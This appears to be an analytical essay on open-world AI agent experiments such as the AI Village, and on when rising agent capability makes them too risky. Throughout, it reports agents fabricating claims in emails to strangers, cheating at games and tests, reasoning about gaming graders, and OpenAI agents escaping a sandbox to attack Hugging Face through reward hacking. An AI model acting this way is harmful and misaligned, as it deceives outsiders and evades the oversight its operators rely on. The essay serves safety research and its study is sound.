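# When experiments with AI agents in the open world become too risky to run

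## What open-world agent experiments are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In an open-world experiment, researchers let agents interact with real websites, services and people outside the researchers' control. The aim is to learn how agents handle long, loosely defined tasks, which exam-style tests cannot show. Early agents were clumsy, and their mistakes mostly just slowed their own work. Newer agents are much more competent, and researchers disagree about how capable an agent may become before such experiments need to be restricted, redesigned or stopped.

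A long-running example is the AI Village, which the UK-based non-profit Sage has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Agents built on models from competing companies each get a computer, share a group chat and work on goals that Sage sets. The public can watch them on the AI Digest website.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text (most current models also take in images) and puts out text. It cannot click on anything itself, so a program around the model, which developers call a scaffold, turns the text into actions. In *How the AI Village works*, published in June 2026, Sage's director, Binksmith, explains the cycle step by step.

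The program starts by assembling a prompt. In the Village, this contains a description of the agent's situation, its tools and its current goal, then the agent's memory, then the latest chat messages and the agent's own recent actions. The model replies in a fixed format, picking one tool and filling in the details, such as the coordinates to click, the text to type, the command to run or the message to send to the chat. The Village's server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it into a new prompt, and the model replies again.

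Suppose an agent's goal is to sell T-shirts. In one turn it opens the website of a printing service, in the next it clicks on "add product", and the following screenshot shows that the click missed. After hundreds of turns, the agent may or may not have set up a shop.

The cycle has no natural end. In KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), software engineer Carl Brown describes a program that keeps asking the model what to do next, and tries each answer, until its budget runs out. When one approach fails, the agent therefore tries another. This persistence makes agents useful, but it also makes it hard to foresee everything they will try.

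A model can only work with the text that fits into its context window, the amount it can take in at once, and hours of clicking produce more text than that. The agents therefore need a separate way to store memories. After every 40 actions, the Village's program prompts the agent to write down whatever it should keep. The note goes onto the end of the agent's memory file, and a fresh session begins. When the file grows too long, the agent rewrites it in shorter form. The file carries over from one goal to the next, for months.

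Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that when agents condense their notes, they tend to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them. An agent can then start a later session treating an unchecked claim as fact. For example, during a contest to sell merchandise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with reports of interface errors, which primed it to treat the next misclick as another bug. The AI Village team, in its review of 2025, could not tell whether a fresh copy of the model would have done the same. Results from the Village therefore reflect a model together with its accumulated notes.

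### What the agents have to work with

Each Village agent has its own Linux computer, where it may install any software. Sage also gives it a Google Workspace account with email and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agents share a credential that lets them put websites with databases online.

An agent's endowment is the money, accounts, credentials, computing power and contacts it starts with. Its affordances are the things it can do because of its tools, accounts and permissions. Its reach is the set of people and systems it can affect. A small endowment can lead to a long reach. For example, Sage gave agents Google accounts, and because many websites accept a Google account as a login, some agents used theirs to join Substack, Twitter and a service that prints and ships goods to order. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then gained 98 newsletter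 subscribers within a week, although Sage had not supplied a list of readers.

Sage usually announces a new goal in the chat on a Monday. Goals have included raising money for charity, organising an event, reducing global poverty, playing a chess tournament and, occasionally, doing whatever the agents choose. Binksmith says staff intervene very rarely. In a 20-hour week, they typically sent the opening message and one to four steering messages. Agents need approval before they contact strangers. Staff step in when the software breaks, and sometimes when the agents badly misread a goal, though they often let the agents continue to see where the misreading leads.

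In the Village's first months, any viewer could write in the chat. People helped stuck agents, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, once newer models could work without help, because it wanted to see strategies the agents came up with themselves. The agents are still not fully separated from outsiders, since they browse the web and receive email from them.

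The experiment is cheap to run. Binksmith put the cost in June 2026 at around $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure. With 15 agents running 20 hours a week, that is roughly $8 for an hour of one agent's work. A small charity can afford such an experiment, and so can many people who are less interested in supervising it.

The Village has also grown quickly. It opened with four models, which Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The table combines figures from the AI Village review, Binksmith and Kozobarich. Its last column multiplies the number of agents by their hours over a five-day week.

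| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 200–250 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | more than 300 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 1,080 |

The August row covers only the main Village. Sage also runs a smaller one where people can talk to the agents. The cost estimate dates from before the working day doubled, so the cost is probably higher now.

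Supervision has to keep pace with the agents' activity. Even in June, Binksmith wrote that the team did not examine or notice a great deal, and the weekly agent-hours have more than tripled since. Sage has opened its full record of transcripts to outside researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyse it. This helps with research after the fact but does little to catch a harmful email when an agent sends it.

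### Benchmarks, sandboxes and products

A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of problems and uses a scoring rule to produce a number. Outsiders need never notice the test. An open-world experiment gives up most of that control. The AI Village team calls its results "existence proofs" because they show that a behaviour can happen, but little about how often it would happen in another run. Only one copy of each model runs, and the agents interfere with one another. For example, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The Village can't establish whether this reflected something about o3, something about groups of agents, or bad luck that week. Kozobarich compares the project to a field site, which seems right, since researchers go there to find out what to look for.

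A sandbox is a computing environment built so that what an agent does inside it cannot affect outside systems. One example is TerraLingua, a simulated world from the technology company Cognizant. Its agents move around a two-dimensional grid, collect energy, talk to near neighbours, leave written artefacts for later agents to find, and eventually die. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) presents it as a way to study groups of agents before organisations deploy similar systems where the stakes are higher. Agents there can starve or mislead each other without harming bystanders, meaning people or organisations that an experiment affects without their consent. But a simulated world contains only what its designers thought to put in. The Village's agents encountered spam, squirrel-themed hoaxes from online trolls and a rejection letter from a charity, and few designers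 would have thought to include all of these.

Agents may still behave unnaturally in the real world. The AI Village review notes that by late 2025 the agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct date and added "in this simulation". This weakens the claim that open-world studies show how agents act when the stakes are real. It is also a safety concern, because an agent that treats its surroundings as a simulation may take less care with the real people in them.

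Commercial products are harder to tell apart from experiments, because they use the same models and the same cycle of prompt and action. They differ mainly in purpose. A customer wants a task done and the company wants few surprises, whereas researchers run experiments partly to see unexpected behavior. This difference may not matter to the people the agents affect. iLands, a platform for AI companions, gives its agents email addresses and has them earn tokens through small jobs. An agent with no tokens goes dormant. In August 2026 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord asked publicly whether other people were also getting emails from agents that claimed they might soon die without help. In September one such agent pitched a story to the radio station KALW, whose reporter traced the messages to what looked like faulty code that had made the agents wrongly register that they were running out of tokens.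 No researcher had set this up, but an open-world experiment could have produced the same kind of emails.

### Studies that news reports run together

Stories about AI agents "loose on the internet" tend to mix three kinds of study.

In long-running field experiments, researchers give agents an ongoing presence in the world and observe them over weeks or months. Examples include the Village and Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. The goals are open-ended, and the researchers deliberately allow unexpected things to happen.

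Capability tests with deliberate internet access are narrower. An evaluator gives the agent a defined task, connects it to the live web because the task requires it, and stops when the agent has succeeded or failed. Sage has tried something similar by giving a Village goal to one agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole group. Kozobarich points to recent work on "open-world evaluations", which argues that long tasks in rich settings are the best guide to how agents will function in real workplaces. Such a test may involve contact with outsiders, but the evaluator can usually say beforehand which websites and people the task involves.

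Sandboxed tests that agents escaped belong to a different category, because the researchers never meant the agents to touch anything real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test by exploiting a previously undiscovered vulnerability and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Guide's *I’m not trying to convince you of anything* mentions this episode alongside the agents that write to researchers. The two cases have little in common, because the letter-writing agents used email, an ordinary tool, while the agents in the cybersecurity test gained access that nobody had granted them.

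This affects how people can limit the harm. In a field experiment, much of the risk comes through accounts that the researchers gave the agent and can take back. When an agent escapes a test environment, the problem is the environment's containment, and a rule on how many emails the agent may send wouldn't fix it. So the Hugging Face attack is poor evidence that open-world designs are inherently reckless. It still matters to the people who run them, because it shows what current models can do when they try to get around a restriction. It also matters because a sandbox is the obvious place to move an open-world experiment that has become too dangerous, and that only works if the sandbox can contain the agent.

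### The same design with a different agent inside

Sage adds a new model to the Village whenever a leading developer releases one. Each new model gets much the same computer, accounts and cycle of actions as its predecessors but behaves quite differently. According to the AI Village review, o3 regularly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone and a budget, while its successor GPT-5.2 had shown neither fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as if it were trapped when it was misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight.

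Better scaffolding could explain some of the improvement. Binksmith reports that Sage ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and noticed no major difference in competence. This suggests that the models themselves caused the improvement, though the comparison is rough. Sage also lengthened the working day and adjusted the agents' instructions over the same period, and one copy of each model is a very small sample.

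Much of what kept the early agents harmless was their limited ability and the obstacles they met online, rather than any written protocol. When they tried to recruit people for a psychology experiment in September 2025, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors) and platform errors held them to 39 of the 126 responses they needed. A month later, during the campaign against poverty, they spent their last day failing to fix an indentation error two spaces wide. Both accounts come from AI Digest's timeline, where a Claude model wrote the summaries and may have made mistakes, but the team's own review gives the same general picture of fumbling. These limits disappear when a better model arrives, even if the experiment's rules stay the same, so a judgment that the Village's design was safe in April 2025, when it was running GPT-4o, may not hold for later models.

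If the agent in one of these experiments improves while its endowment, permissions and supervision stay the same, at what point does the likely harm to outsiders outweigh what the researchers can still learn? Should they then restrict the experiment, redesign it or stop it?

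## The case for continuing to run agents in the open

Supporters of open-world experiments think researchers should keep running them because otherwise they won't know what agents do when nobody is steering them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in his 2025 post *My pitch for the AI Village*. He gave the project $100,000 and guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that funders of AI safety should spend $4 million a year on it. He had pitched the idea to Sage in August 2024, and he admits his bias in a footnote. He also told a commenter that he would probably move his own donations elsewhere once the Village had about $400,000 a year for computing.

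### Finding what nobody thought to test

A laboratory can discover an ability only if someone there thinks of the right test for it. In the Village, nobody breaks the goal into steps for the agents, and they can ask people for help, which most benchmarks rule out. Kokotajlo described the project as a search for abilities that current agents may already have, given enough time and the right tools. For example, some models might prove manipulative over long periods. Agents in large teams might help one another recover from errors, and so complete longer tasks than tests of a single agent would suggest.

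He also thought ignorance was itself a danger. "We are currently driving fast, and accelerating, into the fog," he wrote. If agents change in unexpected ways over long runs, researchers who notice early have time to prepare. Not running the experiment doesn't prevent agents from changing in the same ways elsewhere.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes the more technical argument that benchmark scores can be either too high or too low. (One of the paper's 18 authors works on the Village.) Scores can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. They can be too low because a capable agent may fail over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. The paper therefore proposes adding a few long, messy tasks alongside the benchmarks, with people helping the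 agent past incidental obstacles and then reading its logs closely. This shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and such abilities may soon become widespread.

In one experiment, researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People had to step in five times, but the researchers blamed the agent for only one of these, when it lost track of its credentials. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's review cost about $975. The experiment revealed a risk that a coding benchmark would not have, which is that a spammer could repeat the process cheaply. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they announced the result.

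The agent also did something that nobody had set out to test. It had asked for help with the missing credentials, but it made up a phone number for Apple's form. The researchers only found out when they went through the logs later.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar approach to security. Researchers ran agents with memory and email in a live laboratory for two weeks, hoping to find "unknown unknowns". Kozobarich recounts one case in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but both had relied on the same sign of identity, which may have been compromised, and then treated their agreement as a second check. The agents would have passed a test that scored only the outcome.

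It is less clear that any of this requires the open internet. Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" broadly enough to include Claude playing Pokémon in a sandbox. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers told the agents to introduce themselves to other members of the lab, not to strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also states that failures in groups of agents take time to emerge and that testing each agent separately misses them, but it recommends assembling the whole system in a sandbox or another controlled environment that closely resembles the real one.

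The case for long, unscripted runs is stronger than the case for involving outsiders. In partial defense of involving outsiders, Kapoor and colleagues argue that convincing sandboxes become harder to build as agents improve, until the real setting is both more accurate and less work. Some questions also depend on how outsiders respond. A simulated App Store could not have shown whether Apple would approve the app.

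### Making mistakes while they are cheap

Supporters can also argue that agents will make mistakes among real people sooner or later, and that these mistakes do the least harm while the agents are weak. For example, the AI Village team found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails while promoting a poverty tool and a game. Most contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or how many people had taken up the game. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had sent the rest to addresses that didn't exist.

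Kozobarich traces one of these claims to a polite rejection, probably an automatic one, from the charity Heifer International. The agents recorded it as evidence that their tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A more competent agent might have sent the same claim to 300 working addresses.

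Sage first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. It later added the approval step. An agent submits the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains that agents had overestimated how much people would value their messages, or hadn't considered it at all. Agents still don't need approval to answer someone who wrote first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

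In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, a member of the Village team described another minor mistake, in which Gemini tweeted its own Twitter password and got itself banned. The team member gave this as a reason to be careful about bank accounts, since an agent could leak those details through the public livestream too. Sage lost a Twitter account, and learned that agents can leak credentials before it trusted them with any money.

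This is a very good argument for having started in 2025 but a weaker one for continuing, because as long as models keep improving, today's agents will always be weaker than next year's, and a mistake now will always look minor by comparison. The argument therefore gives no point at which to stop. It also covers only the mistakes that weak agents can make. Sage could learn about spam from clumsy agents, but nobody can learn how to prevent break-ins to a company's servers from an agent that can't carry one out. The AI Village team wrote that it could have foreseen its agents' failures, but that their severity was hard to predict.

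### Was the Hugging Face attack visible in the Village?

OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. AI Digest then ran a comparison in which the Village team claimed that many of the surprises had been visible in the Village for quite a while. If the claim is right, it would be strong evidence that open-world experiments give early warning.

The two settings were very different. The Village had 27 agents built on 27 models, with internet access, a group chat, an address for contacting staff and cybersecurity safeguards that were always on. OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly on separate tasks, without internet access or any approved way to communicate, and sometimes without those safeguards. The table lists the team's comparisons. The last column is an outside judgment because the team didn't grade them.

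| What OpenAI's agents did | What the team had seen in the Village | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Organised around a leader | Some models, above all DeepSeek-V3.2, appointed themselves leader | Fair |
| Formed teams with their own goals | GPT agents left an election task in January 2026 to run its infrastructure | Good |
| Faced a conflict between solving the task and staying in scope | Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play a saboteur because the others might vote it out of the project | Weak |
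| Chased scores by illegitimate means | o3 cheated on a personality test and GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle | Good |
| Worked mostly on impossible tasks | Agents told to reduce global poverty stayed within bounds | Opposite result |
| Reasoned about how to game the grader | Many agents considered adjusting the scoring during a summer 2026 goal | Good |
| Left notes that helped them coordinate | Agents wrote guides for newcomers, and Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms | Weak |
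| Divided up the work | Agents did this routinely, often even when competing | Good |
| Put the group ahead of their own tasks | Agents drifted from their goals, but not for the group's benefit | None |
| Got in one another's way | Agents interfered with one another's code | Good |
| Accepted dubious instructions from other agents | Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to GPT-5.5's inadequate plan for a leader | Fair |
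| Changed priorities under time pressure | Agents kept checking the clock, though the team had not studied this | Weak |
| Refused to take part, in some cases | Sonnet 4.6 rejected a fictional performance measure that DeepSeek was promoting | Fair |
| Did not alert people, citing the risk of social engineering | GPT-5.6 agents limited their own outreach more than Sage required | Weak |

Some of this was public before the attack. In its review, dated 2 February 2026 on the AI Village blog, the team reported that the only checkmates in the chess tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. The team also described OpenAI's models abandoning their goals for infrastructure work, and false beliefs spreading through the group. The blog's post about the agents' attempt to train a leader is dated 8 July, shortly before the attack.

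But the team made this comparison after the incident and cites no earlier prediction that agents in a closed test would find a way to communicate, escape and attack another company. It acknowledges the benefit of hindsight and says it picked observations that fit the incident. With more than a year of transcripts to search, it could probably have found a parallel for almost anything in OpenAI's report. The team also says it was less surprised than most people, which is believable, but it published no odds beforehand that anyone could check.

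The differences between the Village and the attack are more informative than the similarities. OpenAI considered reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by illegitimate means, the main cause of the attack, and most or all of the agents involved had impossible tasks. The Village's agents also had impossible tasks but didn't turn to desperate strategies. The Village team hypothesizes that this is because nobody rewards or selects its agents for success. If so, the Village lacks one of the main causes of the attack, however long it runs. It also can't show agents secretly setting up a way to communicate, because Sage gives them a group chat on the first day.

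Kokotajlo had hoped that public villages would eventually let the world watch thousands of AIs working together a few months earlier than it otherwise would. Instead, a group of roughly that size formed inside a company's private test in July 2026, when the Village still had a few dozen agents.

The Village did give researchers a useful list of things to watch for, such as cheating and false claims that spread from agent to agent. Someone planning a test with 1,200 agents would have benefited from reading it. The team could test the early-warning claim more fairly by publishing its predictions for the next generation of agents, with probabilities, before the next incident.

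### The exchange beneath the pitch

Two commenters on *My pitch for the AI Village* raised objections about risk. One thought that tests of AI capabilities do more harm than good unless their makers work to stop developers from using them as targets. A company that can repeat an open-world test can keep adjusting its model until the result improves. The other commenter credited ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that became a standard test for image recognition, with starting the past decade's rapid progress.

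Kokotajlo agreed that the project could do harm mainly by helping developers go faster. But he said the same objection would apply to any serious evaluator, including METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He thought METR's work was probably good, and he asked whether he should be suppressing information about what AIs can do. The first commenter replied that sharing information was different from building something that gives companies easy, repeatable feedback. The commenter wasn't sure the existing Village had this problem, but thought the larger versions Kokotajlo imagined probably would.

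The Village of 2025 does seem a poor training target, because it had no overall score and no repeat runs. These gaps also make it weak as science. Researchers could make its results easier to compare by standardising the goals and repeating the runs, but that would also make the Village easier to train against.

The same commenter expected a successful Village to inspire imitators who wouldn't care about safety. Kokotajlo replied that the commenter's worries were his main concern, and described his own position as "a leap of faith in humanity". He thought that some people would use the knowledge badly, but that a better-informed public would still make better decisions overall. This is a reasonable answer about the spread of knowledge, but it doesn't address imitators, who could easily copy the set-up without learning anything from the findings. Careful researchers can at least publish their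 precautions along with their results. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time, and they stopped their own practice runs before these reached Apple's review queue.

A later commenter who had followed the Village for months concluded that it was unlikely to reveal serious multi-agent risks before they appeared in real deployments. The commenter argued that the first alarming disaster probably wouldn't come from agents pursuing innocent goals, and that the agents' endearing failures left viewers thinking they were mostly harmless. Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant the project mainly as a scary demonstration. He did worry that it might systematically understate what AI can do, because the models had not trained on the Village's tools and kept getting in one another's way. The July attack supports the commenter's point about innocent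 goals, since it came out of a cybersecurity test rather than a charity drive.

### How far the view could extend

Kokotajlo ends his post with a wish list. He wanted several teams with goals that sometimes conflict, and something like bank accounts, so that agents could take tips from viewers and spend them on more computing power or on paying people. He wanted agents to be able to rewrite their own scaffolding and prompts and start modified copies of themselves. He also wanted some eventually to run on their own hardware using open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate without the developer's involvement.

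Each of these would remove a current constraint on the agents. Without its own money, an agent can't hire help. An agent that can rewrite its scaffolding could rewrite any limits Sage has built into it. If the model runs on the agent's own hardware, no AI company can cut off its access. Kokotajlo was optimistic about the bank accounts because the Village records everything by default, so agents would find it hard to misbehave. Recordings only prevent harm if someone reads them in time, though, and Kokotajlo accepted that someone might trick or scam the agents.

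Sage has not gone nearly this far. Binksmith's June 2026 list of what the agents have does not include a bank account. The fictional timeline at the end of the pitch, which Kokotajlo offered as a picture of success, runs to late 2027. By then some of the agents operate their own servers and manage their own training, during an explosion in AI capabilities. The pitch gives no level of capability at which the experiment should stop.

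## The case that harmless experiments turn dangerous as agents improve

The argument for having a stopping point begins with the reason the early experiments did so little harm. It runs as follows:

1. The agents' incompetence acted as a safeguard. They often tried to do things that the researchers hadn't intended, and usually failed.
2. Better models fail less often, so each new one weakens this safeguard.
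3. If the researchers leave the rest of the design alone, nothing replaces it.

An experiment can therefore become dangerous even if nobody decides to take a bigger risk and the agents don't become malicious. An agent trying to help a charity can easily take an unsanctioned action, which is one outside the scope the researchers intended, whether or not they expressly forbade it.

### When bad addresses protected people

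The Village's email campaign of late 2025 is the clearest example of incompetence acting as a safeguard. Over two weeks, four Claude agents (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) sent roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most went to addresses that didn't exist, and only a few dozen reached anyone (Tekofsky, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, 21 November 2025).

When the agents promoted their puzzle game, they mostly started with accurate emails and drifted from the facts after five to ten. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. In the poverty campaign, Opus 4.1's memory contained both Heifer International's rejection and another agent's claim that the charity had validated their tool, and Opus 4.1 repeated the claim in its emails.

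An earlier version of Tekofsky's report, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, explained what had limited the damage: "Luckily their fanciful nature protects us as well." A few dozen out of 300 is roughly one in ten, so with working addresses the same agents could have reached about ten times as many people without behaving any worse.

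Other models behaved differently with the same tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven, but made up endorsements in some. So the number of bad emails seems to have depended heavily on which models Sage was running.

### A better agent with the same inbox

On Christmas Day, five weeks after Tekofsky's report, the Village's goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison worked out from the Village's logs that the agent got Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. The agent's session ended three times before it finished the message, and each time it resumed where it had stopped. It sent the email about six minutes after it reported finding the address. It had already written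 to two other well-known programmers that morning.

The message to Pike invented no partnerships, so in that respect the agent behaved better than in the earlier campaign, but this time the email arrived. One successful search isn't a trend, and finding a programmer's address on GitHub is a different problem from finding the right person at a charity. Still, it shows that a small change can be enough for the safeguard to fail.

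Sage reacted quickly to the complaints that followed. Binksmith told Willison that the team had changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails, and that it probably should have done so when the agents started writing to organisations during the poverty campaign. By then the team had known about the problem for at least five weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also admitted that it was too slow to reassess the trade-off in its own tests.

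Willison first thought that Sage should have switched off the email accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent with a full computer and a browser could register for free email elsewhere. Removing an account therefore only restrains agents that aren't capable enough to open another one.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute because it assumes that the researchers don't change the design. Sage did, adding a rule in December and an approval step later. The argument is more convincing as a claim that safeguards are added later than new models. Sage adds models as soon as developers release them, but it changed its email policy only after a stranger got angry.

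### Expected harm per run

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. The expected harm from one run of an experiment is the product of four factors:

*chance of an unsanctioned attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage within reach × chance that nobody stops it*

The second factor is the chance that the attempt would work if nobody interfered, and the last is the chance that staff or outsiders don't interrupt it in time. When the Village's agents recruited people for a psychology experiment, staff stepped in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. But staff discovered the 300 emails only after the agents had tried to send them.

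The numbers in the table below are invented. The strong agent attempts something unsanctioned much less often than the weak one, in one run out of 20 instead of one out of two.

| Factor | Weak agent | Strong agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsanctioned attempt | 50% | 5% | ÷ 10 |
| Chance that it succeeds | 2% | 25% | × 12.5 |
| Damage within reach | $1,000 | $20,000 | × 20 |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
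| **Expected harm per run** | **$5** | **$200** | **× 40** |

The weak agent causes harm in one run out of 200 and the strong agent in one out of 100, a doubling that someone who only counted incidents might not notice. Most of the increase in total harm comes from the size of each incident.

A strong agent can do more damage than a weak one even if researchers give both the same accounts. It can use a Google account to open several others and build an audience, while a weak agent gets stuck at the login page. The strong agent may also work too fast for the same staff to supervise. But if the possible damage stayed at $1,000 and supervision worked as well as before, the strong agent's expected harm would be $6.25, barely more than the weak agent's, because its greater skill would roughly cancel out its better behaviour. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much damage an agent can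 do, which researchers can limit when they design the experiment.

A stronger agent is safer only if the chance of an attempt falls enough to outweigh the combined increase in the other three factors. Here, those three together multiply the risk by 400, so the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 50% to below 0.125%, or one run in 800.

The model is crude. An experiment has a separate set of factors for each kind of unsanctioned action, and the total is the sum across all kinds. An agent may have become very reliable with email but still be untested on hacking, because its predecessors couldn't hack anything. The model also covers only a single run, while the Village's weekly agent-hours have grown 27-fold since it opened.

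Under this argument, harm need not rise forever. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an agent that already succeeds a quarter of the time can become at most four times as successful. If developers kept making attempts rarer after that, and the damage within reach stopped growing, expected harm could peak and then fall.

### How fast the agents have changed

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even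 chance of succeeding at tasks that would take a newly hired professional two hours. This doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the Village's first four agents, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which had found Pike's address on its own a month earlier. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined the same chart.

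The figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it has measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the task lengths might be inflating the 50% horizons of leading models, and that a correction could lower them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out 60%. A 60% reduction would still leave a 16-hour horizon above six hours, more than six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

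*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't explain away the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was already past the 2-to-30-minute range.

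The horizon can be connected to the model of expected harm by assuming, as a simplification of METR's curve, that an agent's odds of success rise in proportion to its horizon. If the weaker agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, its odds are 1 to 49. An agent with a horizon 16 times as long would have odds of 16 to 49, or a success rate of about 25%, which is the strong agent's rate in the table.

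However, METR's tasks are tidier than the open world, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. According to the Village's own 2025 review, Opus 4.5 produced 18 exhibits for a virtual museum and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced eight, a much smaller gap than the one between their horizons. The number of exhibits doesn't measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, as horizons do, but METR's figures probably still overstate how quickly an agent's effect on strangers grows.

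In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes this objection about work inside AI companies. He argues, partly from OpenAI's data, that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate, by a large and growing margin, the length of real research tasks that agents can finish. By OpenAI's own estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by task, with a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing certain kinds of infrastructure code.

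So Naam is probably right that agents on real work are far from a 16-hour horizon. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still a problem for researchers who review an experiment's safeguards once a year. The argument from clumsiness depends on agents improving faster than the precautions around them, and even OpenAI's lower figures are consistent with that.

METR's latest results suggest that the improvement is also uneven (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models keep gaining on tasks with checkable answers but remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

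Open-world experiments could become more dangerous because an agent could become very good at reaching people long before it became good at deciding whom to leave alone. Developers can train models on problems with answers that are easy to check, such as whether an email address works or a password opens an account. It is harder to check whether a stranger would want the email, because that is a matter of judgment.

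Progress may also be speeding up. METR used internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is about right, a safety review that would have stayed valid for a year in 2025 may now stay valid for six months.

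### Better agents that raised less money

One result from the Village seems to contradict this argument. In 2025, the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity. When Sage repeated the goal in 2026 with much more capable agents and a similar number of hours, they raised $510. If skill gives agents more influence over outsiders, the total should have gone up.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives several reasons why the newer agents raised less money. In 2025 people could write in the Village's chat, and viewers were the main source of donations. By 2026 Sage had closed the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The new agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which don't usually have money to give.

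Sage had also changed the rules. During the campaign, one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that a strict rule restricted unsolicited outreach to humans. The comparison is therefore between weak agents that had an audience and strong agents that were restricted in contacting strangers. Tekofsky rejects the conclusion that the newer agents are worse at fundraising, and points out that they made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

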